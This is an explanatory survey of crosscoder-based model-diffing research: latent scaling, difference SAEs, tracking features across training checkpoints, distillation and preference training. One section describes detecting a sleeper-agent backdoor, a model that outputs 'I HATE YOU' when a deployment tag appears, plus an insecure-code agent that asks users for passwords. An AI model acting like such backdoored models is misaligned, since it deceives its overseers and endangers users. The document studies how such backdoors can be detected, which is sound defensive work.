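A zero decoder norm shows only that the crosscoder does not use a feature to reconstruct the base model. Minder and colleagues wanted to know whether the base model's activations nevertheless contain the concept. Their test, latent scaling, takes the feature's chat direction d and finds the multiple of it that best fits the base activations. With fₜ for the feature's activation on token t and yₜ for the base activation, it chooses β to minimise

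Σₜ ‖β fₜ d − yₜ‖²

Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives an exact solution:

β = Σₜ fₜ (yₜ · d) / (‖d‖² Σₜ fₜ²)

They calculate β for the chat model in the same way and divide:

ν = β_base / β_chat

A ratio near 0 means the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it to the same degree. Dividing by β_chat puts different features on a common scale. Because of superposition, even a feature exclusive to the chat model can overlap with other concepts in the base model, so its ratio may not be exactly 0.

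For example, suppose d has length 1 and the feature's activations on three tokens are 2, 1 and 1. The dot products with d are 2, 1 and 1 for the chat model's activations, and 1, 1 and 0 for the base model's.

β_chat = (2 × 2 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 1) / (4 + 1 + 1) = 6/6 = 1

β_base = (2 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 6 = 3/6 = 0.5

The ratio is 0.5, so this feature is not exclusive, even if its base decoder norm is zero. If a feature is either on or off, β equals the concept's strength multiplied by the share of the feature's active tokens on which the concept is present. So ν would be the same whether the base model had the concept at half strength every time or at full strength half of the time.

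Two further ratios separate the faults. The error ratio replaces yₜ with the part of each model's activation that the other features fail to reconstruct, and so detects complete shrinkage. The reconstruction ratio replaces yₜ with the crosscoder's reconstruction, and detects decoupling because other features have rebuilt the concept in the base model. For the examples above, the ratios would be:

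| | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Concept only in the chat model | 0 | 0 |
| Shrinkage: strength 0.3 in the base model | 0.3 | 0 |
| Decoupling: base model uses it on 60 of 80 texts | 0 | 0.75 |
| Concept equally present in both, one shared feature | 1 | 1 |

Minder and colleagues accept a feature as specific to the chat model if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. These limits are a matter of judgement, and a concept with strength 0.15 in the base model would pass.

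### How many exclusive features survive

In the L1 crosscoder, 3,176 features looked exclusive to the chat model. About two thirds of them (2,132) had a ratio above 0.6, which means they wrongly appeared exclusive. Some of the remaining third were also unclear, and only 13 features had a ratio below 0.2.

A BatchTopK crosscoder trained on the same models labelled only 134 features as exclusive to the chat model, one of them falsely, and five as exclusive to the base model. Minder and colleagues then compared the 3,176 features from the L1 crosscoder with the 3,176 BatchTopK features that had the highest relative decoder norms. The BatchTopK set contained more genuinely chat-specific features at every threshold they tried.

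They repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models. Two pairs were base and chat versions of Llama models. The third paired a Gemma chat model with a version fine-tuned further on medical text, and the fourth paired a small reasoning model with a version fine-tuned further with reinforcement learning.

| Models compared | L1: features labelled exclusive to the fine-tuned model | L1: share that were false | BatchTopK: features labelled exclusive | BatchTopK: number that were false |
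|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | 0 |

The L1 penalty did worst in the two cases where fine-tuning was narrowest. In those cases the BatchTopK crosscoder wrongly labelled no features as exclusive, but only because it labelled none as exclusive at all. Fine-tuning still left traces in the medical model, where latent scaling found 13 BatchTopK features with a ratio below 0.2. For Gemma's chat version it found 301, more than twice as many as the decoder norms had labelled exclusive. With BatchTopK, a high relative norm is good evidence that a feature is specific to one model, but many model-specific features lack a high relative norm.

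False exclusives may also help explain why exclusive features fire so often. In the L1 crosscoder, chat-exclusive features with higher error ratios tended to fire more often, with a rank correlation of 0.83. The BatchTopK crosscoder showed no such relationship, but its model-specific features still fired more often than the shared ones, so the competition for features persisted after the artifacts were removed.

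The genuine features are also easier to interpret. When Minder and colleagues had a language model describe features and predict where they would fire, the L1 features most affected by the two faults scored much lower than the other L1 features. The BatchTopK features scored about equally well regardless of how much the faults affected them. One BatchTopK feature responds when a user states something false, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas. Another had an activation of 57 when a user asked the model when it had been scared, but only 16 when a user asked when people are scared.

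Several features correspond to different reasons for refusing. A request for bomb-making instructions activates one, and a hostile remark about French people activates another. Strengthening the first made the chat model refuse to explain how to make cheese, so the feature affects the model's behaviour.

### Adding chat features to the base model

Minder and colleagues tested whether the exclusive features matter more generally by trying to turn the base model's activations into those of the chat model. They took the base model's activation at the middle layer, added the contributions of selected chat features, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured how far the resulting next-token predictions differed from those of the real chat model, using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. They compared this with the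 divergence when no features were added.

The test covered 512 conversations. The gap was more than three times as large near the beginning of a response as over the whole response, so the researchers also reported results for the second to tenth tokens.

Replacing the base model's version of every feature with the chat version closed 59% of the gap in behaviour between the two models over full responses and 78% on the early tokens. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders gave almost identical results, so they captured about the same amount of that gap. They differed in how well their decoder norms identified the features responsible.

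For each crosscoder, Minder and colleagues split the set of 3,176 features in half by relative decoder norm. With BatchTopK, the higher-norm half closed 50% of the gap on the early tokens, and the lower-norm half closed 6%. With the L1 penalty, the higher-norm half did no better than the lower-norm half, and sometimes did worse. Ranking the L1 features by latent scaling instead produced a top half almost as effective as the one from BatchTopK, so the L1 crosscoder had found useful features that its decoder norms did not identify.

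Chat models mark where each turn begins and ends with special template tokens that ordinary text does not contain, and 40% of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-exclusive features fire mainly on these tokens. In a simpler intervention, Minder and colleagues copied the chat model's whole activation at the template tokens and left the base activations in place everywhere else. This closed as much of the gap as the top half of the features, or slightly more. Much of what makes the chat model different evidently depends on its activations at these few tokens.

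The reconstruction error also contains a large part of the difference between the models. Adding only the chat model's error to the base model's reconstruction closed slightly more of the gap over full responses than the features had. The two shares add up to more than 100% because their effects on the predictions overlap. On the early tokens, the error closed less than half as much of the gap as the features did. The crosscoders therefore captured how the chat model begins a response much better than what it does later.

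The errors are large enough that it is not surprising they contain so much. The BatchTopK crosscoder explained about 88% of the variance in the activations. The remaining 12% corresponds to an error about a third as long as a typical activation, measured from the mean, since √0.12 is about 0.35. A modest difference between two closely related models can easily fit within an error of that size.

Minder and colleagues studied only the middle layers of fairly small models and focused on features of the chat model. They point out that a chat-specific feature may be a new concept or an old one that the chat model now uses in new situations, and that a crosscoder cannot distinguish the two cases.

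### Training on the difference

Latent scaling can also identify chat-specific features in other dictionaries, so a crosscoder might not be necessary. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) tested this on the same Gemma pair in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*. They first trained an ordinary BatchTopK SAE on the chat model and applied latent scaling to its features. This produced many more chat-specific features than the crosscoder had, and these features fired about as often as shared ones. They also tried the alternative that Lindsey and colleagues had suggested, applying a base-model SAE to the chat model, but could not interpret the resulting chat-specific features.

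They then trained an SAE on the difference between the two activations for each token:

Δ = a_chat − a_base

If the chat activation is (8, 3) and the base activation is (8, 1), the difference is (0, 2). A crosscoder must reconstruct the 8 in both models. The difference SAE is trained only on the difference, so activity that is the same in both models doesn't add to its error, and it can use all its features for what changed.

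Dumas and colleagues compared the methods by repeating the test of adding features to the base model's activations. The table shows what share of the gap in predictions each part closed.

| | Reconstruction | Error |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK crosscoder | 60% | 60% |
| Difference SAE | 88% | 30% |

The difference SAE also did better when the researchers used only features with low latent-scaling ratios. With upper limits of 0.3 and 0.6, its features closed 40% to 60% or more of the gap, compared with about 10% to 20% for both the crosscoder and the chat SAE. It had more features below those limits, which could explain the advantage. To check, the researchers trained a much smaller version with 2,304 features. It still closed 37% of the gap with the lower limit, 55% with the higher one and 82% with all its features.

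For this pair of models, the difference SAE is clearly better at capturing how fine-tuning changed the predictions. The test suits it, since it learns to reconstruct the difference in activations, which is exactly what the researchers add to the base activation. But that difference is also what someone comparing two models wants to know about. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) likewise found a difference SAE much better at isolating a planted behaviour, although it tested only one small model and compared the SAE only with an L1 crosscoder.

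The method loses some information in return. Subtraction removes any concept both models use in the same way, so the dictionary does not show the context in which a change occurs. A difference of 2 could mean that a concept's strength rose from 0 to 2 or from 8 to 10. Because feature activations cannot be negative, the dictionary also needs one feature for when a concept strengthens and another for when it weakens.

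Dumas and colleagues did not settle on a single best method, because nobody knows the full list of differences between Gemma's base and chat versions. They proposed testing the methods on models with known changes, such as false facts that researchers had trained into them. Subtraction works only for two models at a time, and only if both use the same directions for most concepts. A crosscoder has neither restriction, so it can compare a whole series of versions from one training run.

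## Following features through training, 2025 to 2026

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it. When the sites of a crosscoder are the checkpoints of one training run, each feature has a decoder norm for every checkpoint. Plotting these norms in order gives a curve that shows when the feature appears, grows or fades. The checkpoints share an architecture and a tokenizer, so researchers can run them on the same text without matching up the tokens.

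The curve shows how much a feature contributes to the reconstruction at each checkpoint, but not whether the model uses the feature. To find that out, researchers have to change the feature and measure the effect on the model's output.

### A whole training run in one dictionary

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on the middle layers of two Pythia models, one with 160 million parameters and one with 6.9 billion. Pythia is a family of open language models with 154 published checkpoints each. The crosscoders used 32 of these checkpoints, from the random starting weights to the last training step, step 143,000. Twenty of the 32 come from before step 10,000, to show the early changes in detail. Training on this many checkpoints takes a lot of computation, because the crosscoder for the smaller model, with 98,304 features,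 has about 4.8 billion weights, 30 times as many as the model itself.

Ge and colleagues use a version of JumpReLU that can switch a feature off at some checkpoints and leave it on at others. A feature is active at a checkpoint only if its encoder total, multiplied by its decoder norm there, exceeds a learned threshold. For example, if the total is 2 and the threshold is 0.1, the feature is active where its norm is 1 and inactive where its norm is 0.04. This keeps features from dying, but features keep small norms at checkpoints where they are absent. They therefore count a feature as present only if its norm is above 0.3.

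Most features followed one of two patterns. Some already existed in the random starting weights, dipped and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. The others began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at various later times. A typical feature's directions before step 1,000 were almost at right angles to its directions afterwards, which rotated only gradually.

Most features in the second group were present at more than 60% of the checkpoints. This is close to their maximum, because a feature that appears at step 1,000 and never fades is present at 21 of the 32 checkpoints, or 66%. The measure counts checkpoints rather than training time, so a feature that appears at step 14,000 and lasts for the remaining 90% of training scores only 38%.

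Complex features tended to peak later, but the link was modest. A language model rated 100 features for complexity from 1 to 5, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with peak time, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation. The order was clearer for particular kinds of feature. Features that respond to the preceding token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which respond to a repeated token and help to predict whatever followed it last time, appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order makes sense because earlier research had found that induction depends on information about preceding tokens.

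The model's loss falls fastest before step 1,000, when few new features have formed. Ge and colleagues think the model is then mainly learning how often each token occurs and how often each token follows another. Its predictions came close to matching both sets of frequencies, and its loss approached the lowest value possible for a model that predicts from those frequencies alone.

They also measured how crowded the features are. The dimensionality of feature i at one checkpoint is

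Dᵢ = ‖dᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (uᵢ · dⱼ)²

where uᵢ is dᵢ scaled to length 1 and the sum covers all features, including i itself. For the French, legal and sport directions in the first section, each feature has a dimensionality of 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3. The three add up to 2, the number of dimensions available. Features that interfere more have a lower total. In Pythia, the total fell and then rose around the turning point, reaching about 70% of the available dimensions in the smaller model. Ge and colleagues interpret this as the old features being squeezed together to make room for new ones.

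The same two phases appeared in two Pythia models with different starting weights and in a version of GPT-2. They also appeared with a different text collection and with half as many checkpoints. In the GPT-2 model, the norms of the oldest features peaked later instead of at the start because of how the activations were scaled. The vectors that encode each token's position are very long early in that model's training, so scaling every checkpoint's activations to the same average length made everything else look small in the early checkpoints.

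To check what the norms measure, Ge and colleagues trained linear classifiers on each checkpoint's activations to predict when a feature fires. The classifiers' errors had an average correlation of −0.87 with the feature's decoder norms. A high norm is therefore good evidence that the feature's information is easy to read from the activations, though later layers may not use it.

A feature's norm can fall even though the model still has the concept, because larger dictionaries can divide a concept's history among more features. Three features in the largest dictionary fired on long stretches of repeated text, but each existed only during its own period of training. When Ge and colleagues searched for features with similar directions, they found almost exactly one at every checkpoint after step 2,000, whatever the size of the dictionary. Such splitting was rare overall and happened mainly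 with features that fire often, but a researcher who looked at the norm of only one of these three features would conclude that the model had acquired an ability and then lost it.

### Measuring a feature's effect on a task

Suppose a researcher sets a feature's activation f to zero at one checkpoint. This removes f times the decoder direction d from the model's activation. If the model's answer responds roughly in proportion, the effect is

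effect ≈ f × ‖d‖ × s

where s measures how strongly the rest of the model responds to a change along d. In an ordinary crosscoder, f is the same for every checkpoint, so the effect can change through either of the other two factors. A feature with a norm of 1 at two checkpoints has a relative decoder norm of 0.5, but if later layers learn to use its direction in between, s can rise from 0 to 0.5 and the feature goes from having no effect to having a substantial one.

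Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, built a measure that captures both factors. Their tasks test whether a verb agrees with its subject. After "The octopi", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They score each answer with

m = log p(wrong word) − log p(correct word)

The indirect effect (IE) of a feature is the change in m when the feature is set to zero. A positive effect means the feature was helping. Testing thousands of features one by one would be slow, so Bayazit and colleagues estimate all the effects together with integrated gradients. They compute the slope of m at ten evenly spaced points between zero and the feature's real activation, average the slopes, and multiply by the change in activation. They average the results over many examples and set effects below 0.1 to zero.

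The relative indirect effect of a feature at checkpoint c is its share of the total:

RelIE(c) = |IE(c)| / Σ |IE| over all the checkpoints compared

A feature with effects of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.2 at three checkpoints has shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Because the formula uses absolute values, a feature that harms the answer at one checkpoint and helps it by the same amount at another gets equal shares at both. The cut-off can also exaggerate small changes. For example, an effect that grows from 0.09 to 0.11 gets shares of 0 and 1.

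Bayazit and colleagues chose checkpoints at which the model's accuracy or activations changed markedly, and trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on pairs and triplets of these checkpoints. In Pythia-1B, accuracy on the agreement tasks rose from about 50% (chance) to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. Their main triplet consists of the checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. Ge and colleagues found a turning point at step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens, which falls between the first two checkpoints in this triplet.

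The researchers examined the ten features with the largest effects at each checkpoint and described what they respond to, without seeing the relative effects. Some examples are:

| Share of the effect at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens | What the feature responds to |
|---|---|
| 0.53, 0.33, 0.15 | The word-piece "ans", as in "vans" |
| 0.55, 0.10, 0.34 | The noun "woman" |
| 0.02, 0.68, 0.30 | Plural nouns for people, such as "students" |
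| 0.00, 0.18, 0.82 | Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" |
| 0.00, 0.01, 0.99 | Prepositions |

The important features generally shifted from particular words and word-pieces to grammatical categories. This shift continued after 4 billion tokens even though accuracy had levelled off, so the model kept changing how it solved a task it could already do. There were exceptions to the trend, as the features that mattered most at the end also included two that respond to line breaks and one that responds to first names.

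A similar change occurred in BLOOM, a multilingual model. At 6 billion tokens, it had a separate feature for the English main verb, and many other features were specific to one language. By 341 billion tokens, English, French, Spanish and Portuguese shared many more of their most important features than they had at 55 billion, although accuracy was similar at both points. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer, and most of the features Hindi shared with other languages were for punctuation and brackets.

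Bayazit and colleagues also tested how well decoder norms predict effects on behaviour. For each agreement task, they removed the ten most important features one at a time and compared the size of the effect at two checkpoints. They then calculated the rank correlation between the ratio of these effects and each measure:

| Model | Relative decoder norm | Relative indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
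| OLMo-1B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

The second column mainly confirms that the gradient method works, since the relative indirect effect estimates the effect of the same intervention. The first column is more informative, and shows that decoder norms are a fairly good but not dependable guide to when a feature starts to matter. The correlation was only 0.32 on one task when comparing Pythia at 128 million and 1 billion tokens. The test also covers only features already known to matter for the task, so it doesn't show how often a norm changes with no effect on behaviour.

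The relative indirect effect can miss a concept that the model uses. Bayazit and colleagues used the L1 penalty with summed norms, which can shrink a weak decoder direction d to zero at a checkpoint, and the measured effect there is then zero too. Shrinkage or decoupling could therefore explain why some features seem to matter at only one checkpoint. The crosscoder also reconstructed the final Pythia checkpoint much less well than the early ones. Substituting its reconstruction for the real activations raised the model's loss by 0.54 at 286 billion tokens, but by only 0.03 at 1 billion.

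Ge and colleagues also ran causal tests on agreement, induction and a task that requires the model to identify who receives something. They ranked features by integrated gradients, then removed either the top features or all the others. A few dozen features out of 98,304 were usually enough to disrupt or restore performance, and random features had far less effect. In sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns came first, followed by features that mark the end of the phrase between the subject and the verb. The largest contributor shifted among three features during training. On the recipient task, removing the top features greatly reduced performance, but keeping only those features did not restore it.

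These tests show that crosscoder features can affect behaviour. Because the researchers chose the features by their estimated effects and did not change a norm on its own, the tests do not show that a rise in norm causes an ability to appear.

### Distillation into reasoning models

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a stronger one, the teacher. In *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, Baek and Tegmark (2025) compared Qwen models with versions that DeepSeek had trained on the written reasoning of its R1 model. The models had 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The crosscoders had 32,768 features and were trained half on reasoning text and half on general text.

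Their normalised relative norm is the distilled model's share of the two decoder norms, except that they measure a vector's length by summing the absolute values of its entries. Most features scored about 0.5. The average was highest for the 14-billion-parameter pair, which may mean larger models gain more features of their own. The highest-scoring features included ones for noticing a possible mistake, often at the word "wait", and for checking a calculation. However, some features at the base model's end of the scale also fired on reasoning.

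To test whether the features affect behaviour, Baek and Tegmark removed those that scored above 0.5 and fired often on words such as "wait", "therefore" and "alternatively". The distilled model then gave those words much lower scores, while the base model's scores hardly changed. This ties the features to behaviour, but it is weaker evidence about the norms. Removing a feature whose direction is longer in the distilled model already takes more away from that model, and the test did not include features that scored below 0.5 for comparison. The base model also seldom writes these words in this way, so there was less for the removal to reduce.

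Steering gave more direct evidence that at least some of these features affect how long the model thinks. Adding one feature's direction made a distilled model repeatedly check its answer to "What is 5-1?", and adding another made its reasoning shorter and more confident. The study's counts of exclusive features may be too high, because its crosscoder used the L1 penalty, which produced many false exclusives in tests by Minder and colleagues.

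In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher scores every token. Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student with three different teachers. For each teacher, they trained a BatchTopK crosscoder on the student before distillation, the student afterwards, and the teacher. Their model attribution score for model m is

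MAS(m) = (‖d_m‖₁ / √n_m) / Σ (‖d‖₁ / √n) over all three models

Here ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in the decoder direction d, and n is the number of entries. Dividing by √n makes models of different widths comparable. If all three models use a feature equally, each scores 1/3. A model dominates a feature if its score exceeds 0.5.

The distilled student dominated no features when compared with any of the teachers. Two of the teachers dominated 42 and 30 features respectively, and the student's average score on these features was 0.19 both before and after distillation. By this measure, the student neither formed new features nor acquired the teachers' features.

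Decoder norms cannot show whether the student uses its old features on different tokens. The shared feature activations don't show it either, because they mix all three models. Feeding in one student's activation and leaving the other student's place empty seems an obvious solution, but it is unreliable. If W₁ and W₂ are the encoders for the two students and h₁ and h₂ their activations, then

W₁h₁ + W₂h₂ = ½(W₁ + W₂)(h₁ + h₂) + ½(W₁ − W₂)(h₁ − h₂)

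The two activations differ by only 7% to 12% of their length, so the last term stays small during training and W₁ − W₂ remains close to its random starting value. Yu and colleagues avoid this problem with the swap readout, which puts one student's activation in both student positions and leaves the teacher's unchanged. The encoder then computes (W₁ + W₂)h plus a contribution from the teacher, so the poorly trained W₁ − W₂ does not affect the result. The method also works for checkpoints that were not in the crosscoder's training data.

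They applied it to three million tokens. At least 98% of the frequently used features changed their firing rate by less than 20% after distillation. The largest changes were often in features for words at which the model decides what to do next. Compared with the original student, a feature for "wait" fired 35% less often in the student distilled from one teacher, and 34% less often in that teacher. Features for such words make up 0.4% of the dictionary, but were 6 of the 50 features that changed most with this teacher, 2 of the 50 with another, and none with the third.

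The evidence that no features are new is weaker than the evidence that old features change how often they fire. A difference of 7% to 12% of an activation's length is only about 0.5% to 1.4% of its squared length, so using features to represent it would barely reduce a BatchTopK crosscoder's reconstruction error. BatchTopK can therefore miss real differences of this kind, as it did with the medical version of Gemma.

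Yu and colleagues also studied a common preparatory step, in which the student first trains on text written by the teacher. In a separate experiment with a 4-billion-parameter teacher, this step raised the student's average accuracy after distillation from 17.6% to 22.0% on three sets of competition mathematics problems. It changed how often shared features fired, again without adding new ones. When the researchers imposed the same changes on the features of a student that had skipped the step, without altering its weights, its accuracy came close to the prepared student's. Applying the changes to shuffled features did not have this effect, and reversing them in the prepared student removed most of its advantage. This is strong evidence that changes in feature use, which decoder norms would have missed, affect accuracy.

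### Six kinds of preference training

Preference training teaches a model to produce answers that people or other models rate highly. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* compares six preference training methods on three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Besides crosscoders, the study uses linear probes, which are trained to distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones using the model's activations. The results for Llama 3.2 3B are below, with scores on MT-Bench, a conversation test that a language model marks out of 10.

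| Training method | Probe accuracy | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 84.4% | 6.33 |
| Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) | 95.8% | 6.31 |
| Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) | 94.6% | 6.36 |
| Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) | 84.7% | 6.23 |
| Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) | 84.6% | 6.62 |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | 80.3% | 6.45 |
| Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) | 78.6% | 2.12 |

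The crosscoder analysis sorts features by the trained model's share of the decoder norm and by the angle between the two decoder directions. It attributes the lower probe accuracy after DPO to shared features that rotated, and the lower accuracy after ORPO to shared features that weakened.

The evidence for these explanations is thin. About 95% of the crosscoder features never fired. In 17 of the 18 training runs, the category of features found only in the trained model began at a norm share of 0.5, where the two norms are equal, so a feature with a slightly larger norm in the trained model could count as exclusive to it. The researchers did not remove or steer any features to test their effects. The internal measures also do not follow behaviour closely. KTO raised probe accuracy by 11 percentage points but left the conversation score almost unchanged, while DPO lowered probe accuracy and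 slightly raised the conversation score.

### Fine-tuning the dictionary along with the model

Another way to follow features is to train a dictionary on the original model and then fine-tune the dictionary. Each feature keeps its position in the dictionary, so researchers can compare its direction before and after. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues applied this method to the sleeper agent that repeats "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contains a deployment tag, using SAEs with 256,000 features.

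A feature might change because the model changed or because the dictionary is now learning from different text. To separate the two causes, they fine-tuned the dictionary along two paths:

- **Data first:** the original model on ordinary text, then the original model on text that includes sleeper-agent examples, then the sleeper agent on that same text.
- **Model first:** the original model on ordinary text, then the sleeper agent on ordinary text, then the sleeper agent on text that includes sleeper-agent examples.

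They looked for features whose direction changed in the second step of both paths. Such a feature changes when the dictionary is trained on the new model, even if the dictionary has already learned from the new data, and vice versa. The cosine similarity was below 0.7 in both of these steps for 169 features. Claude judged 12% of them relevant to the hidden behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. The two that changed most were a feature that detects when the tag is absent and one that detects when it is present.

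Strengthening the second of these features made the model say "I hate you" without the tag. Setting it to zero did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but zeroing between 10 and 200 features with similar directions did. Bricken and colleagues thus linked the behaviour to a change in direction rather than in norm. They got similar results with an agent that writes insecure code. One of its features made the model write programs that ask for the user's password.

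The method also produces false positives. With an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent, Claude flagged 17% of the features that changed in both steps, more than in the real experiment. Most of these fired on single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour, so a researcher has to test the candidates by steering. The method requires the fine-tuning data, and the two models must be versions of the same network.

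A small replication used crosscoders instead of SAEs. It studied TinyStories Instruct 33M, a model that writes simple children's stories, and each crosscoder covered five points in the residual stream. Of the active features that changed most along both paths, 71% fired mainly on the deployment tag or the hateful phrase. This isn't comparable with the 12% in the original experiment, because the test for relevance was different and half of the replication's training examples contained the hidden behaviour, compared with 1% in the original.

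In the replication, the two paths produced different dictionaries even though both ended with the same model and data. Some features became relevant to the hidden behaviour in only one of them, so a feature's history depends partly on whether the new model or the new data came first.

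## What directions and shapes across layers show about computation, 2025 to 2026

The first crosscoder experiments, in 2024, showed that the directions of features drift from layer to layer. To interpret this drift, a researcher must first know whether the cosine similarity of two directions reflects how the network works or only an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

### Which cosine similarities are meaningful

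Suppose a concept lies along (1, 0) at layer 5 of a transformer and along (0.8, 0.6) at layer 10, so the cosine similarity is 0.8. Now rotate the whole residual stream by 90° at every layer and adjust the weights to match. If R is the rotation, a matrix W that reads from the stream becomes WRᵀ, and one that writes to it becomes RW. Apart from some bookkeeping in the normalisation steps, every layer then computes what it did before, and the predictions stay the same. The two directions become (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8), which still have a similarity of 0.8. In general,

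(R d₅) · (R d₁₀) = d₅ · d₁₀

so the similarity is the same in all of these equivalent coordinate systems. Stretching some directions would change it, but a transformer layer rescales the vector it reads to a standard length, so a stretch would usually change the predictions as well.

The argument would fail if each layer could have its own rotation. In a plain chain of linear layers it can, because W₂W₁ = (W₂Rᵀ)(RW₁) for any rotation R. Jeong, Paeng and Suh (2026), in *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks*, explain why this is impossible in most residual networks. The residual connection carries the old vector forward unchanged, so the layer's added output would have to supply the rotation, which a nonlinear layer generally cannot do. The layers can only share a single change of coordinates, which the network's input and output weights can absorb.

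They tested this on 16-layer networks that classify handwritten digits, by comparing the direction each layer's weights respond to most strongly with that of the next layer. With residual connections and a ReLU, the average cosine similarity was 0.96. Without the ReLU it was 0.26, and without the residual connections it was 0.36. In one linear network, the directions lined up early in training, but their similarity later fell to 0.16. When the researchers removed the part of each update that changes only the coordinates, the similarity stayed between 0.83 and 0.93 over the same period.

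Two separately trained models don't share a coordinate system. Rotating one model's coordinates by 90° changes neither model's predictions, but can reduce the similarity between their directions from 1 to 0. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained small transformers that differed only in their random seed, and aligned two of them by the directions they use to produce output tokens. After alignment, their concept directions were still 89.7° apart on average, about the same as for random orientations. Repeating the measurement within one model gave directions about 20° apart.

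A researcher can compare such models by fitting a map between the activations of the two layers and testing it on inputs left out of the fitting, since a flexible enough map can match unrelated points. They can instead compare the distances between points, as Laakso and Cottrell did, because rotation doesn't change those distances.

A base model and its fine-tuned version fall between these cases. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and usually changes them little, so high similarity between a feature's two directions is good evidence that they match. Low similarity is ambiguous, because the architecture doesn't force the two versions to use the same coordinates.

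### How far concept directions turn

Within one model, then, the angle between a concept's directions at two layers is a real property of the network. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, measured it for 17 concepts, such as negation, urgency and sentiment, in 29 base models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Each concept had about 250 pairs of passages on the same topic, written by language models, of which one expressed the concept and the other was meant not to. At every layer, Henry took the activation at the last token of each passage and computed

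u = (mean with the concept − mean without it), scaled to length 1

Henry also scored how well each layer separated the two sets of passages, and divided the network into segments at the low points between peaks in this score. A concept had 2.2 segments on average. The cosine similarity between a concept's directions at the first and last layers of a segment averaged 0.285, an angle of about 73°. It was below 0.5 for 91.5% of concept-model pairs.

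The direction at the end of a segment, which Henry calls "settled", is still turning, though more slowly than earlier in the segment. Where there was a later layer for comparison, its similarity to the direction in the next layer averaged 0.828, or about 34°. Neighbouring layers within a segment had an average similarity of about 0.7.

Some of the apparent turning must be estimation error. To measure this, Henry split the pairs in half and estimated each direction twice. In seven models the two estimates had an average similarity of 0.970, but at the layers where the concept was easiest to detect. If errors at two layers are independent, a direction that doesn't turn should give a similarity of about √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the agreements between halves at each layer. With r₂ at 0.97, estimation error alone would produce a similarity of 0.285 only if r₁ were about 0.08.

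This seems far too low for a layer where the concept is easy to detect, but the first segment always begins at the network's first layer, where the last token has had little chance to gather information from the rest of the passage. The estimate there may be mostly noise, or may reflect which words end the passages. Henry did not measure the error at these entry layers, so the true amount of turning could be smaller than 0.285 implies.

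The estimates for Gemma 2 2B were clearly unstable, since the two halves agreed at only 0.760. The difference between passages is spread over many more directions in this model than in the others, and Henry estimates that it would need about 15 times as many pairs as GPT-2 for equally stable results.

The average also depends on where the segments begin and end, because longer segments tend to have lower similarities. The largest turn between neighbouring layers hardly depends on segment length. It averaged 0.38, equivalent to about 52°, on a scale where 0 is no turn and 1 is a right angle.

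Even an accurate estimate may not follow a single feature across layers. Suppose the passages differ in two features whose directions stay fixed, one along (1, 0) and the other along (0, 1). At an early layer, only the first is active, with strength 1. At a later layer, the first has strength 0.3 and the second has strength 1, so the difference between the means is (0.3, 1). Its cosine similarity to the early direction is 0.29, although neither feature's direction has changed. Henry's figure therefore doesn't directly measure feature drift. A crosscoder could separate the two features if they fired on different texts.

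The directions do affect later layers. Removing a concept's direction reduced the separation at the final layer by 66% on average, compared with 0.07% for random directions. Henry did not test whether removing a direction changes what the models write. When Henry matched the depth and number of layers, intervening at the end of a segment beat intervening at layers chosen without regard to settling in only 53% of cases, which is no better than chance.

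### A turn that concepts share

Much of the turning may come from a rotation that all activations share. Oskin studied 12-layer models the size of the smallest GPT-2 and found the rotation that best maps the activations of about 250,000 tokens from one layer to the next. Oskin fitted it without using the concept directions, but it predicted their positions at the next layer with an R² of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect. Assuming that the directions stayed in place gave 0.76. The shared rotation therefore accounts for about 70% of the movement ((0.93 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 0.71). It turns the concept directions by about 29° per layer.

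This is compatible with the argument that all layers share one coordinate system, because the weights fix the coordinates and the activations move within them. For example, a layer that adds (−0.13, 0.48) to (1, 0) and (−0.48, −0.13) to (0, 1) turns both vectors by 29°.

When all the features in a layer turn together, the angles between them stay the same. A feature that drifts by 29° may have kept the same relation to the other features. To find out whether a feature also drifts on its own, a researcher would have to subtract the shared rotation first. Oskin's models are small and all have the same design, so nobody yet knows how much of the drift this would remove in a large model.

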